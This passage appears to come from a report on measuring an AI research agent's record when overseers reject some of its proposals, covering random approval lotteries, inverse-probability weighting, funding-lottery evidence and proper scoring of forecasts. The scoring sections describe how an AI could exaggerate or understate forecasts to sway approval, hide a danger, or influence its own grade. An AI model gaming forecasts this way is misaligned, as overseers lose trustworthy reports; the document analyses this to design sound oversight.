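The judge's raw forecasts imply 30 successes among the rejected proposals and an overall rate of 39%. On the approved proposals, the judge's forecasts are 5 points too high. Correcting for this gives 26 successes and an overall rate of 37%, which is still 5 points above the true rate.

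The remaining error arises because step 3 assumes that outcomes are "missing at random" given the judge's forecast. Using a calibrated judge is therefore a form of imputation, and it improves on ordinary imputation only if the judge detects something that the other recorded features don't capture. If an overseer rejected a proposal because of a flaw that the judge didn't detect, calibration can't correct for that flaw.

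Telling the judge what the overseers know would help. However, showing the judge the overseers' reasons for rejecting a proposal would reveal the decision, and approved proposals have no such reasons to calibrate on. The overseers could instead write down their main objection to every proposal before deciding, so that the judge has the same kind of information about all 200.

A judge's accuracy can also vary by subject. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra's predictions shared between 2% and 81% of their variation with the results, depending on the task. If overseers approve mostly one kind of research and reject mostly another, the judge's accuracy on the first kind is weak evidence of its accuracy on the second.

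Wang and colleagues describe a case where results from other projects led to a wrong prediction. A variant of the training algorithm Muon had mostly improved results in those projects, so a simple statistical method based on those results predicted a gain of 0.018. But this project already used Muon, and the variant made the result worse by 0.036. A language model that had seen none of the results from other projects predicted it would be worse by 0.035.

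Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, show how much can remain unknown even when judges look accurate on the cases with known results. They studied 2,497 patients who were still unresponsive after being resuscitated from cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support, the patient dies and nobody learns whether they would have recovered. For this or similar reasons, 1,429 of the patients had no usable outcome. Three to five experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of recovery if treatment had continued. Shen and colleagues treat these estimates as expert opinion, not as the truth.

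They then compared prediction models on both groups. Two of the models ranked patients with known outcomes almost equally well, with ranking scores of 0.882 and 0.884. For the other patients, the model trained only on known outcomes differed from the experts' estimates by 41 percentage points on average, while the model trained on those estimates differed by only 5. But training on the estimates made that model's probabilities much worse for patients with known outcomes. Its Brier score on them was 0.407, worse than answering 50% every time, compared with 0.116 for the other model.

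The model with the good Brier score may overestimate the chances of the patients whose treatment was withdrawn, since doctors may have acted on signs that weren't in its data. Or the experts may underestimate those chances, since they may share the beliefs that led their colleagues to withdraw treatment. The worked example has the same disagreement. Imputation from approved proposals gave the rejected ones a success rate of 35%, the overseers estimated 5%, and the true rate was 20%. A laboratory would know only the first two numbers, and better forecasts for the approved proposals would not show how far off either estimate was.

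## Approving some rejected proposals at random

The most direct way to find out how the rejected proposals would have done is to run some of them. If the overseers choose which ones, they will pick those they nearly approved, and the results will again come from a selected sample. A lottery avoids this. Mutz, Wolbring and Daniel explain in *Sollten Förderentscheidungen partiell durch Lotterien ersetzt werden?* (2023) that a lottery, like the random assignment of proposals to reviewers, balances large enough groups even on things nobody recorded. The overseers' private knowledge therefore can't distort the sample. Monedo's randomly approved loans worked in the same way.

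### How to run the lottery

1. Remove the proposals that overseers rejected as unsafe, and list them separately in the record.
2. Sort the rest by how firmly the overseers rejected them. The worked example has 40 borderline proposals and 40 clear rejections, and this section assumes that none of them was unsafe.
3. Fix the odds for each group and write them down. The example uses 1 in 4 for borderline proposals and 1 in 20 for clear rejections.
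4. Have someone other than the overseers hold the draw, and keep a log that others can check.
5. Put the winners in the same queue as ordinary approved proposals, without telling the people who run them which ones the overseers rejected.
6. Give each winner the same budget, time limit and kind of registered threshold as an approved proposal.

The overseers should record their verdicts before the draw. An overseer who dislikes the lottery could keep a proposal out by calling it unsafe, so a second person should confirm each safety exclusion. The sorting in step 2 doesn't have to be accurate, because bad sorting makes the estimate less precise but still right on average.

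If the laboratory holds a separate lottery for each proposal, the number of winners varies, and about 13% of the time no clear rejection runs. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) mentions a way to draw a fixed number, called systematic sampling. The laboratory shuffles the proposals within each group and lays them along a line, borderline ones first, giving each a length equal to its chance of winning. The line here is 12 units long. The laboratory picks a random point in the first unit, then marks a point every one unit after it, and the proposals on which the points fall win. Each proposal keeps its stated chance of winning, and the draw always selects ten borderline proposals and two clear rejections.

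Step 5 is easiest when AI agents run the experiments, since a new agent can work from the registered proposal alone, as in Kanke's study. People in a small laboratory may remember which proposals the overseers rejected. The laboratory can ask them afterwards to guess which of the proposals they tested came from the lottery. If they guess much better than chance, their results deserve less trust.

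### Inverse-probability weighting

On average, 12 rejected proposals are run and 3.2 succeed. The raw success rate is about 27%, above the true rate of 20%, because the lottery selects borderline proposals more often and these are more likely to succeed. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this, as in the earlier reweighting of approved proposals, but uses the lottery's known odds instead of the overseers' approval rates.

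| Group | Rejected | Odds | Average number run | Average successes | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 40 | 1 in 4 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Clear | 40 | 1 in 20 | 2 | 0.2 | 20 | 4 |
| All | 80 | | 12 | 3.2 | | 16 |

The weighted rate is 16 out of 80, or 20%. Adding the 48 successes among approved proposals gives 64 out of 200, the true overall rate of 32%.

To see why this works for any set of proposals, let p be a proposal's odds, Y its outcome if someone runs it, and R a variable that equals 1 if it wins the lottery and 0 if it doesn't. The analyst records R × Y ÷ p for each proposal. This equals Y ÷ p with probability p, and 0 the rest of the time, so its average value is:

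p × (Y ÷ p) + (1 − p) × 0 = Y

Each proposal therefore contributes its true outcome on average, even though most are never tried. This holds only if p is known and greater than zero and the draw doesn't change Y. Unlike the earlier reweighting, this method doesn't require outcomes to be "missing at random" given the recorded features.

A method that is right on average can still give an inaccurate estimate. If each proposal has its own lottery, the variance of the weighted number of successes is the sum of (1 − p) ÷ p over every proposal that would succeed. The 12 borderline proposals that would succeed add 3 each and the 4 clear rejections that would succeed add 19 each, for a total of 112. The standard error is the square root of this, about 10.6 successes, or 13 percentage points for the 80 rejected proposals and 5 points for all 200. Drawing a fixed number of proposals from each group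 instead reduces the 13 points only to about 12.

Most of the variance comes from the four clear rejections that would work. If one of them is approved at random, it counts as 20 successes and adds 25 points to the estimate for the rejected proposals.

| Successes seen among clear rejections | How often | Average estimate for rejected proposals | Average estimate for all proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
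| None | 81% | 15% | 30% |
| One | 17% | 40% | 40% |
| Two or more | 1% | 65% or more | 50% or more |

About four times in five, the laboratory sees no success among the clear rejections, and its estimate then tends to be too low and looks more precise than it is. An analyst who calculates the standard error from three borderline successes and none among the clear rejections gets 7.5 points instead of 13. It is safer to calculate the standard error before the draw, using a range of plausible success rates for each group. If two clear rejections run and both fail, the laboratory has learned little about the other 38, because both would fail about a quarter of the time even if half of the clear rejections would have worked.

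This error shrinks as the record grows, unlike the error from imputation. With 2,000 proposals and the same odds, about 120 rejected proposals would be run, and the standard error of the overall rate would fall from 5.3 points to 1.7.

The lottery also shows whether the overseers' alternatives were better than the proposals they replaced. If a proposal loses the draw, its alternative runs, so each alternative also has a known chance of running, 3 in 4 if the proposal was borderline and 19 in 20 otherwise. Weighting the alternatives' results in the same way gives an average of 25%, 5 points higher than for the rejected proposals.

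### Setting the odds

Under the variance formula, a given budget yields the most precise estimate when each proposal's chance of approval is proportional to the square root of the ratio of its expected success rate to its cost. If an alternative would otherwise run, only the proposal's extra cost over that alternative counts. Proposals that are very likely to fail need fewer runs because their outcomes are less uncertain, and cheaper proposals should be approved more often because each result costs less.

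| Odds for borderline proposals | Odds for clear rejections | Average number run | Average successes | Standard error for rejected proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | 12 | 3.2 | 13 points |
| 15% | 15% | 12 | 2.4 | 12 points |
| 19% | 11% | 12 | 2.7 | 11 points |
| 50% | 50% | 40 | 8 | 5 points |

If all proposals cost the same to run, the odds in the third row give the most precise estimate from 12 runs. The odds in the worked example produce more successes but a less precise estimate. They would give the most precise estimate only if a clear rejection cost about eight times as much to run as a borderline proposal.

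The formula requires a success rate for each group, which is what the laboratory is trying to find out. If the overseers think that clear rejections almost never work, the formula will give those proposals a tiny chance of being approved. If the overseers are wrong, the few successes that turn up will then change the estimate drastically. Setting a minimum chance of perhaps 1 in 20 limits this effect. The laboratory could also get forecasts from the AI or an outside judge, and base each group's chance of approval on whichever predicted success rate is higher.

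Using two groups with very different odds gives the overseers' labels a lot of influence, because moving a proposal from "clear" to "borderline" makes it five times as likely to run. Goldberg and colleagues criticise funders' lotteries for similar jumps. In these lotteries, funders usually accept the top proposals, reject the bottom ones and give those in between equal odds. In data from two machine-learning conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation, changing one review by one point could change an applicant's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points.

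Their alternative is to make the probability of selection rise in a straight line with the score. The funder multiplies each score by a fixed slope, then adds the same amount to every result. That amount is chosen so that the probabilities, after being cut off at 0 and 1, add up to the number of places. In their example, four candidates compete for two places with probabilities of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. A steeper slope makes selection follow the scores more closely, and a flatter one makes it closer to an equal lottery. A laboratory would need to replace the cut-off at 0 with a small positive minimum, because a proposal with no chance of running cannot contribute a result.

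Repeated draws are another way to avoid tiny odds. *Research Funding*, an early case for funding lotteries, suggested letting good applications that lose one draw enter the next, four months later. If a clear rejection enters four draws at odds of 1 in 20, it has an 18.5% chance of winning at least one, so each success would count as about 5 instead of 20. To keep its weights stable, *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* similarly bases them on the chance that a case would have been accepted in any round so far. The laboratory would have to run about seven clear rejections instead of two, but it could spread them over more than a year.

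The laboratory could also hold the draw before the overseers see the proposals, so that the overseers could not change a proposal's odds by changing its label. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar draw by Freiraum, a German programme that funds new ideas in higher education. In 2024, Freiraum drew 500 of 5,792 eligible short applications by lot and only then asked for full proposals and sent them to reviewers. Those reviewers could still reject the winners, whereas the laboratory would run every winner that passed a safety check. It would also keep the list of winners sealed until the overseers had judged every proposal. If every proposal had a 1 in 10 chance of being drawn, about eight of the 80 rejected ones would run, and the overall rate would have a standard error of 6 points.

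### How a lottery can still mislead

If a laboratory enters only borderline proposals in the draw, to avoid wasting effort on the others, it learns nothing about the success rate of the 40 clear rejections. The borderline proposals succeed 30% of the time. Applying that rate to all 80 rejected proposals gives 24 successes and an overall rate of 36%, which is 4 points too high. Without data on the clear rejections, the laboratory can conclude only that the AI's overall rate is between 30% and 50%, before allowing for chance in the draw.

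Teams that know an overseer rejected a proposal may also give up on it early. Suppose this turns a third of would-be successes into failures. The weighted success rate of the rejected proposals then averages 13% instead of 20%, and a larger lottery would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. A team that badly wants to prove an overseer wrong could cause the opposite error.

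Changing the odds in response to early results creates a less obvious bias. After a few failures on a topic, it seems sensible to run fewer proposals of that kind. But Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that this makes simple averages too low. Suppose a laboratory runs one rejected proposal on topic A and one on topic B, and then runs a third on whichever topic did better, choosing A if they tie. If a and b are the true success rates, the bias in the average recorded rate is:

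Topic A: −½ × a × (1 − a) × b

Topic B: −½ × b × (1 − b) × (1 − a)

If 30% of the proposals on each topic would work, A's recorded rate averages 27% and B's 23%. A topic that starts with a lucky success gets more runs, which tend to pull its average back down towards the true rate. A topic that starts with an unlucky failure gets fewer runs, so its average tends to stay low.

Nie and colleagues prove this for any procedure that meets two conditions. Better results so far must never make an option less likely to get the next trial, and when an option isn't chosen, its results must not affect which other option is chosen. Many standard methods for balancing exploration against reward meet both conditions. The topic with the best proposals can even have the largest bias.

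A laboratory can still adjust its odds if it records each proposal's odds at the time of the draw and uses them to weight the result. The earlier derivation still holds because each proposal's odds are fixed before its own draw. However, the odds must never fall to zero, as they do for the losing topic in the example. Nie and colleagues also describe using a separate set of results that had no influence on later choices.

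Proposals excluded from the lottery remain unscored. If the overseers had rejected ten of the 80 as unsafe and kept them out of the lottery, the missing scores would make the AI's overall rate uncertain across a range 5 percentage points wide, in addition to the error from the lottery.

A lottery can also change what people and AI systems submit. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications to one of its grant schemes rose by about 70% after the academy began choosing winners at random from applications that met a quality threshold. An AI might likewise submit more weak ideas if each has some chance of being tried. If it added 100 hopeless proposals and the overseers marked them all as clear rejections, about five more would run and fail. The weighted estimate would correctly fall to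 21% on average, whereas the straight-line comparison of reviewers gave 28%. But the laboratory would have wasted about five experiments. The next section discusses how a lottery affects whether the AI has reason to forecast honestly.

### Lenders that give everyone a chance

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) studies lenders that use repayment data to improve their future decisions. The paper simulates a new bank that makes a profit if at least 70% of its loans are repaid. The bank starts by lending only to people above some credit score, on a scale from 300 to 820, and trains a model on their repayments. When the first cut-off is 650 or higher, the model's decisions are essentially useless, however much data the bank collects. A lower first cut-off works better in this example, but with any fixed cut-off, the bank never learns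 whether the applicants below it would have repaid.

They prove that a lender which starts out too strict may never discover the best rule, even if that rule is a simple cut-off. This can happen with learning methods that change a model only when it makes a mistake on its training data, because the model may never make one on the applicants the lender accepts, as in the lending example from Valdrighi and colleagues.

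Kilbertus and colleagues propose giving every kind of applicant some chance of a loan. Accepting everyone on a coin toss would provide ideal data, but they consider this unacceptable in practice, since in a court it would mean releasing defendants at random. They show that much smaller chances are enough in principle. In one version, the lender accepts everyone it expects to be worth the risk and accepts others at random, with a chance that falls from nearly one half for borderline applicants towards zero for the least promising. A lender could also use a fixed rule instead of a random draw, such as accepting every tenth application, though people who know the pattern can exploit it.

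They tested these rules on records of criminal offenders in Florida, treating release like the granting of a loan. A fixed cut-off did slightly better at first, but the rules that kept exploring soon overtook it. By about the hundredth of 200 rounds, they were ahead on total benefit, even counting the losses from their early experiments. The test was a simulation that treated the records as complete, but Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that the records probably had selective labels themselves.

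Whether exploration is worthwhile depends on how much the future matters. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) analyses a simple case in which decision-makers ignore differences between applicants. One version supports continued exploration, as Kilbertus and colleagues recommend, but the answer is very different if later rewards count for less than earlier ones. A lottery would therefore be more useful to a laboratory at the start of a long programme than shortly before it plans to replace the AI. A late lottery may still be worthwhile if one model's record helps the laboratory judge the next.

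### What research funders have found

Research funders already use lotteries, though mainly to save reviewers' time and reduce bias. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) reports that New Zealand's Health Research Council was the first major government funder to use one. According to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), most schemes draw at random from proposals above a quality threshold. They therefore resemble a lottery among borderline proposals and provide no evidence about clearly rejected ones.

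The closest precedent for a laboratory is "Experiment!", a Volkswagen Foundation programme for risky research that added a lottery in 2017. According to Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, staff shortlisted 80 to 120 applications per round, and a jury chose the best 15 to 20. The foundation then drew as many again at random from all the eligible applications, including the jury's choices. In both the jury-selected and the randomly drawn groups, 60% of projects led to publications. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) reports that patents and effects on later funding and careers were also similar.

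This could mean that the jury's final choices were no better than chance, but the evidence is weak. Publishing something is a low bar for success, and the programme made only 183 grants, including those from before the lottery. In the worked example, the overseers' choices succeed 40% of the time, compared with 32% for a random sample of all proposals. A study would need more than 500 projects in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of that size.

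New Zealand's lottery had the same problem. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 shortlisted researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Those who won funding published 0.95 times as much as those who lost, with a 95% interval from 0.67 to 1.39, so the true effect could be anything from a third fewer publications to over a third more. The losers also carried on publishing, so the comparison measures what the money added, which is not what a laboratory needs to find out.

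Lottery-funded projects can also be harder to score. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* describes an evaluation of 1000 Ideas, an Austrian programme in which a jury picks the fundable proposals and a lottery decides among them. About a quarter of grant holders said their projects had not met their original aims, but most reported no difficulty publishing, often on new methods or unexpected findings. Citations also varied more than for the funder's conventional grants. A laboratory that scored such projects only against their registered thresholds would miss some of what they produced.

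Overseers who decide when to use a lottery may rarely use it. Panels at the Swiss National Science Foundation drew lots for only 8 of 134 fellowship applications, according to *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications*. Letting panels choose when to draw lots may be reasonable for breaking ties, but a laboratory that wants to measure its overseers' mistakes shouldn't let them choose which of their decisions to test.

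### Are lotteries a waste?

One objection to random approval is that expert judgement, even if imperfect, should do better than a lottery. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) supports this with data on 10,625 papers that a machine-learning conference rejected. Many later appeared elsewhere, so Wang could compare their citations. If the conference had accepted a few more papers each year, choosing those with the highest average review scores would have beaten a lottery by about 7 to 11 percentile points in citations over two years. The gain was largest when there were fewest extra places. Wang could find no citation record for about 30% of the rejected papers, so the result excludes them.

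A laboratory that wants more successes from its rejected proposals should start with the ones reviewers liked most. But those results can't show how the rest would have done. A lottery that gives better-liked proposals higher odds keeps part of the benefit of the reviewers' judgement and still lets the laboratory estimate how all the proposals in the draw would have done.

The number of successes the laboratory loses also depends on what the lottery replaces. In the worked example, the 12 lottery winners produce 3.2 successes on average and the 12 alternatives would produce 3, so the laboratory loses none on average. This is because the borderline proposals are slightly better than the alternatives. The two clear rejections produce 0.2 successes, where their alternatives would have produced 0.5. If the lottery instead took resources from 12 approved proposals, which succeed 40% of the time,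 the laboratory would lose 1.6 successes on average. It could reasonably accept that loss in order to check 80 decisions that it otherwise couldn't check.

A second complaint is that lotteries override people's judgement. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* sets out a principle that a funder should never support a proposal while rejecting a clearly better one. Knoke reports that critics at a 2022 Volkswagen Foundation conference also warned of arbitrary decisions. The foundation partly agrees. Its *8 Theses for Introducing a Random Element* describes a lottery as blind to quality, and says it needs a quality check first and cannot replace peer review.

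A lottery that includes clear rejections breaks that principle on purpose. The principle makes sense for picking the best proposals, but less so when the aim is to find out whether the overseers can recognise them. The overseers also keep a lot of control, since they can approve any proposal they like, exclude anything unsafe and influence the odds for the rest.

Expert decisions also involve more chance than they appear to. Wang cites an analysis of Australian grant panels, which estimated that 59% of funded proposals would sometimes have missed out if different reviewers had scored them. In another case Wang describes, extra government money let a US health institute fund 165 grants it would otherwise have rejected. Their citations per dollar were not clearly different from those of 458 grants that had met the usual standard. But the institute did not choose the 165 at random, so they may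 have been the best of the rejected proposals.

Some funders instead let one reviewer rescue a proposal that the others would reject, which is called a golden ticket. Overseers may accept this more readily than a lottery. But when Wang ranked the rejected papers by how far their most enthusiastic reviewer stood out from the rest, the top ones did about as well as papers drawn at random. Reviewers might use a real ticket more wisely than this ranking suggests. But the probability that a proposal will be rescued is unknown, so the results of rescued proposals can't be used to estimate how the others would have done.

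People may still dislike the idea. In *Funding by Lottery*, Barnett (2016) blamed the slow spread of funding lotteries on resistance from agency staff and politicians, and *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* warns that giving peer review less weight could damage public trust. In Freiraum, applicants split almost evenly between the lottery and conventional review, and most expected conventional review to be fairer and to fund better projects. Experience with a lottery seems to help, as DORA reports that some jurors in "Experiment!" had reservations at first but that all of them ended up in favour. However, those jurors had already removed the proposals they considered unfundable, while a laboratory's overseers would have to accept a lottery that sometimes selects such proposals.

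## Scoring forecasts that influence the decision

A lottery also affects whether an AI has reason to forecast honestly. Suppose the AI states the chance that its proposal will pass the registered threshold, the overseer considers this forecast when deciding whether to run the proposal, and the laboratory scores the forecast only if the proposal runs. The forecast then influences whether it is ever checked, and a false forecast can score better than an honest one. If a laboratory trains a model on its forecasting score, or keeps whichever version scores best, the forecasts may drift towards whatever gets the highest score, even if the AI isn't scheming.

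Under the standard definition (*Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, 2014), a scoring rule is proper if an honest forecast gives the best expected score, whatever the forecaster believes, and strictly proper if every other forecast gives a worse one. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) points out that always paying an expert $5 is proper but gives the expert no reason to be accurate.

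The Brier score is strictly proper. If the AI believes that a proposal has a chance b of success and forecasts f, its expected squared error is:

b × (1 − b) + (f − b)²

The AI can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when f equals b. But this reasoning assumes that the laboratory will score the forecast whatever its value.

### How a false forecast can pay

Suppose an overseer approves every proposal with a forecast of 0.5 or more. An approved proposal scores 1 minus the squared error of its forecast, and a rejected one scores 0. If the AI believes a proposal has a 0.3 chance of success and says so, the overseer rejects the proposal and the AI scores 0. If the AI forecasts 0.5 instead, the proposal runs and the AI scores 0.75, because the squared error is 0.25 whether the proposal succeeds or fails. An approved proposal never scores less than a rejected one, so the AI does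 best by getting every proposal approved.

If the score is instead minus the squared error, the AI has the opposite incentive. When it believes a proposal has a 0.6 chance of working, an honest forecast scores −0.24 on average. If it forecasts 0.49, the laboratory rejects the proposal and the AI scores 0. The laboratory loses a proposal that would probably have worked, and nothing in the results reveals the false forecast.

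The same problem arises in decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. People bet on how each option would turn out, the decision-maker picks the option with the best odds, and the market cancels all bets on the others. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to bet agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports both beliefs honestly, the company picks wind, and the expert earns nothing because they didn't change the wind forecast. If the expert reports 1/3 for solar but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, which the expert thinks is the worse investment, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

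Chen and colleagues credit Othman and Sandholm with first noticing this problem, in 2010. No adjustment to the scores can fully solve it while some options have no chance of being run. If two experts disagree only about such an option, any given forecast has the same expected score for both. The same forecast is therefore best for both, even though their honest forecasts differ.

### Dividing the score by the chance of running

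The remedy Chen and colleagues derive is to give every option some chance of being run and to divide the score by that chance. If a proposal runs with probability p and its forecast would earn S, the expected score is p × (S ÷ p) = S, which the decision no longer affects. This is inverse-probability weighting again, applied to forecasts instead of successes.

Suppose a proposal with a forecast of at least 0.5 now runs with probability 0.9, and any other proposal with probability 0.1. The table shows the AI's expected scores.

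| Scoring rule and AI's belief | Forecast | No lottery | Lottery, score not divided | Lottery, score divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minus squared error, belief 0.3 | 0.3 (honest) | 0 | 0.079 | 0.79 |
| | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.75 |
| Minus squared error, belief 0.6 | 0.6 (honest) | −0.24 | −0.216 | −0.24 |
| | 0.49 | 0 | −0.025 | −0.252 |

The lottery alone isn't enough to make honest forecasting the best strategy. The score for the chosen proposal must also be divided by the probability that the lottery would choose it. Chen and colleagues compare the decision-maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions that are least likely to be marked, unless those questions count for correspondingly more.

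If the AI forecasts only its own proposals, the overseers can run everything they approve. The lottery in the previous section is enough, with each score divided by the proposal's chance of being run, which is 1 for approved proposals, 0.25 for borderline ones and 0.05 for clear rejections. But if the AI also forecasts the alternative that would run if its proposal were rejected, the overseers must sometimes run that alternative in place of a proposal they approved.

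One drawback, as with the weighted successes, is that a few results have a large effect on the score. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes a form of insurance for decision markets that moves this risk from the organiser to a third party. A laboratory can reduce the variation by leaving out the constant and dividing only the squared error by the proposal's chance of being tried. If the AI gives a clear rejection a 10% chance of success, this cuts the standard deviation of its score from about 4.1 to 1.1 without changing its incentives.

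Overseers must also sometimes act against their best judgement. They can make the chance of this as small as they like, but the smaller it is, the larger the scores must be. Chen and colleagues admit that a decision-maker's promise to act this way may not be credible, and an AI that doubts the promise again has an incentive to misreport its forecasts to sway the decision. Proposals excluded as unsafe never run, so no score can reward honest forecasts about them. If the score is always positive, the AI even has a reason to hide a danger that would exclude its proposal.

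The reward for honesty can also be small. In the table, an AI with a belief of 0.3 loses only 0.04 points by forecasting 0.5, and doing so raises the chance of approval from 0.1 to 0.9. If the AI values approval itself at more than 0.05 points, it will exaggerate. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes compensating experts when the decision goes against their interests, so that they no longer care which decision is taken. To do this, a laboratory would need to know roughly how much the AI wants approval.

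It could also increase the rewards for accuracy. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) shows that large enough rewards can outweigh any limited interest the AI has in the decision. But changing the size of the rewards doesn't help if the AI can influence its own grade, because larger rewards also make that influence more valuable. For example, the person who judges whether an experiment succeeded may have read the AI's confident forecast. Registering the threshold for success beforehand leaves less room for such influence.

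### Asking only for a recommendation

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid the lottery by asking the expert only for the best option and its expected value. The decision-maker always follows the recommendation. The Brier score would be a bad way to reward this expert, because it favours options that are easy to predict. A project that is certain to fail can be forecast with no error, while even the best forecast for a project with a 60% chance of success has an expected squared error of 0.24.

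An AI that chooses what to propose can exploit this even if the laboratory runs everything. Suppose the AI in the worked example knows each group's success rate and forecasts 40% for the approved proposals, 30% for the borderline ones and 10% for the clear rejections. Its average Brier score over all 200 proposals is 0.204. If it adds 100 proposals that are certain to fail and forecasts 0% for each, its score improves to 0.136.

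Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a rule which never rewards a bad recommendation can strictly reward honesty only about the expected value of the recommended option's outcome. For a proposal that either succeeds or fails, that is its chance of success. They show that such rules amount to selling the expert shares in the project at a rising price. The expert buys until the next share costs more than the expert thinks it is worth, which reveals the expected value. In one simple version, the score is f × Y − f²/2, where f is the forecast chance of success and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An honest expert who believes the chance is b expects to score b²/2, which is 0.18 for the 60% project and 0 for the certain failure, so it recommends the better one.

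This would work in a laboratory only if the AI held shares in whatever runs, including the alternative. Otherwise it would again gain by exaggerating. An AI that believed a proposal had a 0.3 chance of success would expect 0.025 points from forecasting 0.5, but nothing if the proposal were rejected.

A related rule suits an overseer with a fixed cut-off. If the overseer rejects the proposal, the AI scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the squared error that a forecast equal to the cut-off would have had, minus the squared error of its own forecast. With a cut-off of 0.5, an approved proposal scores 0.25 minus the AI's squared error. Neither of the original lies now raises the AI's expected score. An AI with a belief of 0.3 gets 0 whether it is honest or says 0.5, and one with a belief of 0.6 expects 0.01 if it is honest and 0 if it hides the proposal.

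But the rule has to use the overseer's real cut-off. If the overseer approves anything from 0.3 upwards, an AI with a belief of 0.25 can forecast 0.3 and expect 0.06 points, because it gains points when the proposal fails. Oesterheld and Conitzer rule out this kind of bet, called short-selling, for the same reason. Even with the right cut-off, if the overseer would reject both a proposal with a 10% chance of success and one with a 40% chance, the AI gains nothing by distinguishing them. The rule can encourage good recommendations, but it reveals little about the quality of the rejected proposals.

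Competition between forecasters is another way to avoid a lottery. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), two or more forecasters receive scores that add up to zero, and the decision-maker judges each option by its most favourable forecast. A forecaster that oversells an option risks losing points to a rival with a more honest forecast. In equilibrium, the decision-maker picks the best option, but every forecaster expects a score of zero, so a laboratory couldn't use these scores to measure how good its AI is.

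### Scoring the overseer against the AI

A laboratory might want to learn from its record whether the AI or the overseer knows more. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, asks when an observer can use a test to tell which of two parties is better informed, if one has all the other's information and more. Each period offers a risky project and a safe alternative of known value, and both parties care only about winning the test.

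A simple test works if the AI advises before the overseer decides. Rejected projects don't count. When a project runs, the test compares its result with the value of the alternative, then credits the AI if its advice was right and penalizes it if it was wrong. If the overseer decides first, no test that averages scores in this way can work, because the AI may know that a rejected project was good but can't prove it.

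The test relies on overseers who will run a project they expect to fail, just to show that the AI was wrong to recommend it. Overseers who choose projects on merit would do badly on the test. In the worked example, the 120 approved proposals produced 48 successes, whereas alternatives with a 25% success rate would have produced 30. The test would favour the AI, even though the overseers improved on its advice by rejecting the other 80 proposals. Babichenko also studies parties who choose between two options at the same time. In that setting, no scoring test can both identify the better-informed party and guarantee more than half the value of the best decisions, and choosing at random already achieves half.

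### Do conditional markets measure cause and effect?

Even honest forecasters may answer the wrong question. *Decision Selection Bias* explains that a decision-maker wants to know what each option would cause, while a decision market estimates the outcome given that the option is chosen. In the worked example, a bet pays $1 if a proposal succeeds and is cancelled if the overseers reject it. For a proposal picked at random from the 200, the bet is worth 40 cents, but the chance of success if the proposal runs whatever the overseers decide is 32%.

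The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, argues that this undermines futarchy, Hanson's idea of governing by decision markets. Suppose there is a market on two coins, and the coin with the higher price will be flipped. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B gives the same result on every flip, with a 59% chance that this result is heads and a 41% chance that it is tails. Coin A is the better bet if the flip happens now. But if traders may discover the truth about B before the market closes, a bet on B is worth more. If they learn that B always lands heads, its price will rise and the bet will pay. If they learn that it always lands tails, its price will fall, it won't be flipped, and the buyer will get a refund.

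In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson discusses a real market that tested this example by revealing the truth about B a day before closing. Traders had already priced B well above A. Hanson accepts that such prices are biased, but says this happens because new information arrives after traders set a price and before someone decides. He recommends letting people with inside information trade and announcing decisions just before making them. If the time of the decision is uncertain, each possible time can have its own market, with waiting as one of the options. He also notes that random decisions solve the problem.

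Dynomight proves that no payout works if the market always cancels bets below a certain price, so a cleverer payout alone cannot fix such a market. As in the argument about the two experts, beliefs about what would happen in the cancelled cases never affect anyone's payout. A commenter objects that the bias mainly affects options that are unlikely to be chosen, because traders will sell a bad option once it looks likely to win. Even if this is right, the prices of rejected options would still be unreliable, and a laboratory needs those prices to fill the gaps in its record.

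In research review, the AI usually gives a forecast, then the overseer learns more by reading the proposal or talking to colleagues, and then the overseer decides. Hanson warns against this order. A laboratory should therefore tell the AI whether to forecast the chance of success if the overseers approve the proposal or the chance if it runs regardless of what they think. Scoring only approved proposals rewards accuracy on the first forecast, while scoring proposals chosen by lottery, with each score divided by the proposal's chance of being chosen, rewards accuracy on the second.

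### Publishing a record of forecast accuracy

An AI that forecast 40% for every proposal in the worked example would look perfectly calibrated on the 120 that ran, but its forecasts would be 8 points above the actual success rate over all 200. Scoring only the approved proposals can also make an AI look worse than it is. The AI that knew each group's success rate had a Brier score of 0.204 over all 200 proposals, but it would score 0.24 on the approved ones, because that score leaves out the clear rejections, which were the easiest to predict.

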